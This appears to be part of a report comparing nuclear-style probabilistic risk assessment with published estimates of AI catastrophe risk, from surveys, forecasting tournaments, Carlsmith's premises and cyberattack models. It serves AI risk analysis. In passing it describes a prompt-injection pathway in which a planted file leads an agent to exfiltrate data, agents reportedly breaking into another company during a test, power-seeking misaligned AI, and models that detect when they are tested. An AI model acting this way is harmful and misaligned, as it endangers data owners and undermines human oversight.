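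Defence in depth guards against errors that no margin covers. Suppose the owner of the invented plant proposes to make up for the longer diesel maintenance by having workers connect a portable generator in an emergency. The calculated increase in CDF might be tiny, but the NRC's staff would still ask whether the plant was relying too heavily on a procedure in place of installed equipment. They would also want the owner to consider whether the change created a new shared cause of failure, even if the PRA already modelled some. Aviation regulators similarly prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. If Boeing had classed the MCAS failure as catastrophic, this rule would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

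The NRC also asks more of a PRA when a decision depends more on its numbers. Reviewers compare the PRA with an American standard that sets out how detailed, realistic and specific to the plant each part of the analysis should be. If fires or earthquakes could change the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for analysing them, the owner must use a PRA that meets that standard. An owner can compensate for other gaps in a PRA by accepting a stricter limit.

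Reviewers can apply such standards only to what analysts know how to model. The NRC's staff acknowledge that a PRA still cannot explicitly assess the influence of the organisation running a plant, a gap that Apostolakis listed in 2003. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

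## Single probabilities of AI catastrophe

Regulators took their total risk figures for reactors, airliners and spacecraft from models of how each could fail. Figures for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe mostly come from asking people what they think. Some are one person's opinion, some are the median of a survey or forecasting tournament, and a few come from multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Newspapers tend to quote each figure as a single percentage, even though the figures refer to different events over different periods.

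### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), then wrote on X that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. According to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this was his personal view, not the company's. The article also reported that he considered the risk from today's models low, so his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

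The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gave the period for Hubinger's estimate as ten years in the article but changed it to "this decade" in the summary at the top. If the decade ends in 2030, that leaves a little over four years, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

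*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower. It would be about 35 per cent if he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would remove nearly all the risk.

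Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit their sample is not representative, because they approached people they knew and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

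### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect figures from people who would not volunteer one. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the organisation's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

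AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The question sets no date, so respondents may have had different periods in mind, such as the next twenty years or the next thousand.

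The doubled median probably exaggerates the change in opinion. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached that figure. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

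AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received replies from about 10 per cent of the addresses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

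AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different ways in 2023, and that the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This is good evidence that small changes in wording did not produce the result. But all four questions raised the possibility of something like extinction, so their agreement doesn't answer Dietterich's objection. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

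Who is asked can matter far more than these details. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a similar outcome before 2050, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave 60 to 80 per cent. Others considered the risk low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

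*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% result matches the latest human median, but it is hardly independent support, because language models learn from text in which people discuss such estimates. The agreement may mean no more than agreement between two PRA teams that used the same handbook.

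### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to improve on surveys by asking precise questions and including people with a record of accurate forecasts. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people who have predicted short-term events unusually well, mostly in politics and economics.

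FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 12 per cent among experts and 2 per cent among superforecasters. FRI's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives 20 per cent for experts and 9 per cent for superforecasters for catastrophes from all causes, so the two groups disagreed proportionally much more about AI.

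FRI later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer, but they expected one of the best of these to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Part of the dispute was about timing, since the groups were much closer on the chance of AI having severe negative effects over the next thousand years, which they put at 40 and 30 per cent.

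The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a new panel about an AI catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using its earlier definition. The table shows the median answers. The unconditional figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, and the others from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

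| Group and condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no condition | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median for 2100 was about twice the superforecasters', down from six times. The two panels had different members, so the drop does not show that experts have become less worried.

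The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their lower figures. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances in AI that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. Someone could expect rapid progress and still think it safe, so underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating danger. But the experts' risk estimates for 2100 are five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so a forecaster who reasons as the experts do but expects too little progress will also underestimate the risk.

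### How the question changes the answer

FRI tested how question format affects the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. FRI changed the format and the examples together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Experts may be less easily swayed, but they also have no measured value to base their estimates on.

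Experts give inconsistent answers too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with bias in who takes part.

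Estimates also depend on the size of the harm, as they should. The experts on FRI's 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only 2 per cent to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 per cent chance. A headline about "the risk of AI disaster" could therefore cite either 62 or 2 per cent from the same experts.

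### Comparison with a PRA total

A nuclear PRA starts with a defined end state, such as core damage. Definitions of AI catastrophe vary much more, as this table of figures from 2025 and 2026 shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is included in the table, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025.

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
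| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | Above 10% |
| Williams | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Impacts, published 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 10% |
| FRI experts | At least 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 10% |
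| Survey of 272 experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |

The figure of 10 per cent appears in four of the five rows and means something different each time. Even a single question can combine very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment, and notes that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden disaster. Two AI Impacts respondents may both answer 10 per cent even though one thinks disempowerment is fairly likely and extinction almost impossible, and the other thinks the opposite.

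The total of a PRA is also the sum of modelled accident sequences. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail. They think this assumption is a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything. Researchers have described many routes to catastrophe but have few methods for estimating the probability of each. FRI's forecasters, for example, mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and AI that escapes control, but gave their probabilities for AI catastrophe as a whole.

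AI estimates also lack failure records comparable to those for pumps and diesels. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that a neural network is hard to divide into parts with their own failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They recommend estimating likelihood only in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

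Peer review also covers less of a survey than of a PRA. Grace and colleagues published their survey in an academic journal, so referees could assess how they chose respondents and worded questions. But the referees could not check the reasoning behind 1,321 answers the way a PRA reviewer can check whether a fault tree includes common-cause failure.

The operating record provides little evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, ten years without one would rule out only annual risks above about 30 per cent, and ten years with today's systems would be weak evidence about more powerful ones. Near misses could in principle provide more evidence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. To use this event as nuclear analysts use a precursor, someone would need to estimate how likely it was to end in catastrophe,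 which requires a model of what else would have had to go wrong.

Without such models, readers can't follow the traditional advice to distrust the total and keep the ranking, because there is no ranking. An engineer who rejects the invented plant's total of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ still knows that station blackout probably matters most, whereas Hubinger's 10 per cent gives a reader who rejects it no information about which danger to tackle first.

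The survey of 272 experts is a partial exception, because it asked about 24 risks separately. In the business-as-usual scenario, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safeguards, only five remained above that level, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. Even readers who doubt the percentages can use that list to see which risks the experts considered most likely to cause a catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the results to a single 10 per cent chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, omitting the more useful comparison between risks.

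The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the 18 risks overlap. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, it would be 85 per cent. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be close to 10 per cent. FRI's experts put the chance of a single AI-driven event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. The surveys are not strictly comparable, since losses from inequality or environmental harm could build up without any single event. Even so, the experts who rated the 18 risks either saw a lot of overlap between them or were much more pessimistic than FRI's panel.

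FRI also asked about AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. The median expert put it at about two thirds with rapid AI progress and 30 per cent with slow progress. This relative figure could help a government divide its attention between AI and other risks such as nuclear war, but not decide which AI dangers to address. Some respondents thought AI would be so entangled with other causes that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so the share depends partly on what counts as AI risk.

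### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows what his overall estimate would be if he were certain of the premise in that row and left the other five probabilities unchanged.

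| Premise | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 7.9% |
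| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.4% |

The product is 0.051, or about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh, to 0.74, 0.91, 0.46, 0.74 and 0.46, would double the product from about 5 to 10 per cent. It is hard to see what evidence could show that a premise about an unbuilt technology should have a probability of 0.46 rather than 0.40.

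Carlsmith's reviewers used the same six premises and reached totals from far below 1 per cent to above 70 per cent. The breakdown showed where they disagreed. If two people give totals of 5 and 50 per cent, the totals alone don't explain the gap, but comparing their probabilities for each premise can show whether they differ about how hard alignment is or about whether people could stop a system that had started to seek power.

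Some critics think long chains of premises make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability near 1. Six premises at 0.9 each have a product of 0.53, and ten have a product of 0.35, even if the forecaster would have called the whole story very likely. People may also fail to assume the earlier premises when they estimate a later one. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably hard to control, so the chance of further harm should be higher than it seems today. But a vivid story can seem likely because its listeners don't question each step.

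The chain also leaves out routes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Like a PRA that omits an accident sequence, it therefore underestimates the probability of AI catastrophe from all causes, though its estimate may still be right for the route Carlsmith chose.

Carlsmith's breakdown cannot provide the kind of ranking a PRA does, because it has only one route to catastrophe. If any of the six premises is false, the total falls to zero, so each has a Fussell-Vesely value of 1. Risk achievement worth differs between premises, but it equals one divided by the premise's own probability, so ranking by it only lists the six probabilities from lowest to highest.

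Adding a second route would make the ranking informative. Suppose someone gave a 2 per cent chance to an AI-designed virus causing a catastrophe and added it to Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent. His route would then make up 72 per cent of the total and the virus 28 per cent. Solving alignment would remove at most 72 per cent of the risk, while preventing people from building highly capable AI at all might remove both routes. The 2 per cent is invented, but the example shows what a decision-maker could learn only from estimates for several routes.

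### Whether governments should use the figures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases or established theory, so forecasters have only the third way, their own judgement.

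Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people are good at forecasting ordinary events, but argue that nobody can measure this skill for extremely rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent probability to each of a series of independent disasters whose true probability is 1 per cent. Rejecting the forecaster's figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 such forecasts with no disaster. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be alive afterwards to score the forecast.

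They also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government imposing costly restrictions owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and that a number based on somebody's intuition is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

FRI's results support their doubts about accuracy. The estimates from the two groups in its adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. Whatever the right figure is, at least one group must be wrong by a factor of 13 or more, and months of structured argument did not establish which.

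Defenders of such estimates reply that any decision implies a view of the probability, and that stating the figure at least lets other people challenge it. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm. The precaution is worth the money on average if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.02 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

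The reply is right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice, but a choice implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. FRI's 2026 medians for 2100, 5 per cent among experts and 2.4 per cent among superforecasters, are both far above the risk needed to justify the $10 billion precaution. If the precaution cost $2 trillion, the risk would have to be above 4 per cent, and only the experts' median would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this, where the decision depends on whom the government asks, and the estimates are most useful when almost any of them would lead to the same decision.

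Governments also do not have to base their decisions on expected cost alone. The NRC asks for independent barriers as well as a low calculated risk, and an AI regulator could require independent testing or secure containment without first agreeing on a probability of extinction. It would still have to judge which precautions were worth having. In the example, that judgement depends on the assumption that the precaution halves the risk, which a survey of total risk alone does not test.

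## Comparative and model-based estimates of AI risk

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to break down AI risk in a way that surveys do not, by describing step by step how AI could cause harm and estimating how likely each step is. Their results allow a first look at whether comparisons of AI risks are more reliable than estimates of total risk.

### A PRA workbook for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have followed the nuclear method most closely. They turned it into a spreadsheet that a developer, evaluator or regulator can fill in for one AI system.

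Assessors begin with a taxonomy of hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access (such as to the internet or a company's files), and the parts of the world it could damage. They take one item at a time and ask what new harm would become possible if that item rose to its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider poor performance at useful tasks as well as skill at dangerous ones. This method helps them look beyond commonly discussed dangers, though it can't show that they have found every hazard.

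They then trace pathways to harm, working forwards from a capability as in an event tree or backwards from a harm as in a fault tree. In one example, an attacker plants a document among the files that an AI agent consults. The agent later retrieves it during a routine query, follows its hidden instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, and can use test results as evidence. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for instance, assessors can use that figure to help estimate how often a real attacker would.

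The team then assigns each scenario to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The most likely band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the least likely covers odds longer than 1:10¹². A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest remaining estimate.

The final report card lists the highest risk level in each part of the taxonomy and the highest level overall. It also sorts the scenarios by the kind of damage they would do to society, such as failed infrastructure or a breakdown of government.

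The spreadsheet does not add up the scenarios, so the overall level is not a total in the PRA sense. Suppose a system has a hundred independent routes to the same severe harm, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one occurring is 9.5 per cent, but the report card would show the level for 1 in 1,000. A developer who closed off ninety of the routes would cut the risk by about nine tenths without changing the overall level. The improvement would appear only in a separate table that counts all the scenarios.

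Wisakanto and colleagues want people to use the results to compare different systems, or successive versions of one system. They accept that the absolute levels will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. Some errors of judgement would cancel in such a comparison. But the method takes the maximum, which a longer search can raise but never lower, so a system could score worse than another because its assessors were more thorough. The spreadsheet records how deep each assessment went, which should help readers avoid the worst mismatches. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an early release that users had only begun to test, and they report nothing like the ammonia benchmarks to show how closely independent teams would agree.

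### Nine models of cyberattacks

Researchers can attempt more precise estimates if they ask a narrower question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. For each, it multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The product is the expected annual loss in dollars. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so an AND gate joins the steps.

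The team first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, as a check.

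With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. Some of the estimates without AI had a long upper tail, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI, which lowered the mean.

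The effect can be large. For quantities such as damage, the team's formula for the mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose an attack without AI most likely does $20 million of damage, with a range from $10 million to $200 million, and an attack with AI most likely does $22 million, with a range from $15 million to $30 million. The means are about $48 million without AI and $22 million with it. The estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack slightly worse, but the ratio of the means implies that AI more than halves the damage. The error doesn't cancel because it affects only one side of the ratio.

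The ratios also depended heavily on who supplied the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The human experts' figure for how much AI multiplies the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

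An uneven bias like this can also change the order of the causes. Suppose AI really quadruples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, so the growth in attackers matters more. If the estimated number of attackers with AI is 70 per cent too low, that number will appear to grow only 1.2 times, and the chance of success will rank first. In the team's results, none of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios. Gaining initial access to a network was among the steps where AI helped most in many scenarios, but in others AI appeared to make that step less likely to succeed. Some of this variation may be real, but some probably comes from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

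Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions, which rules out relying on the totals or the precise ratios. They recommend the models for "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". Their results only partly support this advice, since even the direction is doubtful in two of the nine scenarios. The direction is best supported for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, where the human and simulated experts agreed that AI would increase losses.

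Two simplifying assumptions probably raise the estimates: attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and defenders do not improve their defences in response. The sum of the nine losses is not the total risk from cybercrime, because the team had to define each scenario narrowly to make it manageable.

### What the modellers think they can claim

Jackson, Murray, Wisakanto and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts for their September 2026 paper on the state of AI risk modelling. They warn that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because each covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that the risk is below a limit.

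They also argue that agreement on a ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. If two models give very different annual losses but both rank precaution A above B and B above C, a government can start with A. They therefore recommend building several models on different assumptions. However, the ammonia teams agreed on little beyond what ranked first, and models built on the same benchmarks and simulated experts may share errors.

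Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, and 50 per cent of the time if they all depend on one skill that the AI either has or lacks. Modelling these links is laborious because ten inputs form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded.

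Participants in the workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building with the data available, because a model that chains together many poorly supported inputs can look more accurate than it is.

There are no catastrophes to test the models against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the most important inputs keep the same order when different people supply the estimates. A stable ranking could still be wrong. They also suggest testing parts of a model against experiments, such as trials that measure how much AI helps beginners.

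### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but there were so few successes that the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include values below and above 1, so a modeller cannot tell from the trial whether AI increases or reduces the number of people able to do this work.

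The uncertainty grows when a model multiplies the uplifts for several tasks. If three successive tasks had the same uplift of 1.4, the combined uplift would be 2.7, with an interval from 0.4 to 18.

The absolute results are more useful here than the ratio between the groups. More than nine in ten participants failed in both groups, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate with AI extends only to about 13 per cent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that few such novices could have completed the sequence with those models under those conditions. This reverses the usual advice about PRA because the researchers counted the successes directly, whereas the ratio compares two very small counts.

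Risk also depends on how many people try, so a low success rate does not guarantee a low risk. If 1,000 people with similar skills tried, a 5 per cent success rate would mean 50 successes. The trial also provides little evidence about more capable models released since.

### Limits by capability, risk tier and probability

AI developers mostly set limits by capability. Their safety frameworks describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and the developers test whether a model has them. Jackson and colleagues object that many of these descriptions are too vague to enforce consistently. For example, "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon identifies the danger but not how much uplift is too much, so it is unclear whether Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 would qualify.

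The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks providers of the most advanced models to define risk tiers. Providers must define the tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates, in numbers or words. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term. Providers choose their own tiers, as applicants for new reactors may now choose their own risk measures, so two companies could both stay within their limits while accepting very different risks.

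California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Unlike the NRC's limit on core damage, it does not set a maximum probability for such an event.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to connect capabilities and probabilities in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider it more principled to decide first how much risk is too much, because a capability matters for the harm it could lead to. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Like the NRC's limit on a change in CDF, this limit is absolute even though it compares two situations.

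They also thought risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies could use risk estimates more directly if the estimates became more reliable. Regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

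Setting a capability threshold in this way requires an estimate of how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed without AI, even if the developer knows the uplift from AI exactly. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain attack. If 100 people try each year, and each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI, AI could double that chance before reaching the limit. If 1,000 people try, AI could raise it by only 10 per cent.

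Developers have widely adopted capability thresholds, but not the numerical risk thresholds that were meant to justify them. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described company thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Researchers have continued to work on numerical limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the nine cyberattack models, proposes comparing modelled risks with thresholds set by regulators or developers. A January 2026 proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, models both attackers and defences with a network of linked probabilities. The network estimates the probability that a threat crosses a limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

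In such a network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them because the data are sparse. The network also can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Using its output as a limit would require an accurate absolute probability, and Murray and colleagues tell readers not to use the absolute probabilities from their own models.

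*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that quantitative estimates are not always feasible or appropriate. It cites the UK's National Risk Register as an example of another approach, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. The paper also proposes combining probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, much as nuclear regulators combine PRA with defence in depth.

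### Ratings in words

In the system cards it publishes with its models, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Like a single numerical estimate, each verbal rating combines many possible routes to harm into one result, but it has no units.

If Anthropic used the same scale and asked the same question both times, a reader can conclude that it considered Opus 5.5 the riskier model. This comparison has an advantage over most others in the field because one company judged both models, so many of its errors probably affected both ratings. But the verbal ratings do not show how much riskier Opus 5.5 is. Even if each word stood for a tenfold range of probability, the two risks could be almost equal or differ by a factor of nearly 100.

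Readers also can't tell from the words why the rating changed. Opus 5.5 might be more capable, behave worse in tests or have access to more sensitive systems. Anthropic's assessors might also have become more cautious, or learned something that applies equally to Opus 5. In that last case, the earlier rating was too low, and the two models might be equally risky.

Readers can learn more by comparing the evidence in the two cards. If both models were given the same test under the same conditions, the difference in how often they misbehaved is a measurement. It may still predict behavior in real use poorly, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

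The ratings are much harder to compare with anything outside Anthropic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 per cent, while the NRC's working limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year. "Very low" could reasonably describe either figure, so a regulator could not check a "very low" rating against a numerical limit or another developer's "low".

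Anthropic could make its comparison more reliable by rating Opus 5 again with the evidence and method it used for Opus 5.5. Similarly, a nuclear plant owner uses the same PRA to calculate core damage frequency before and after a modification.
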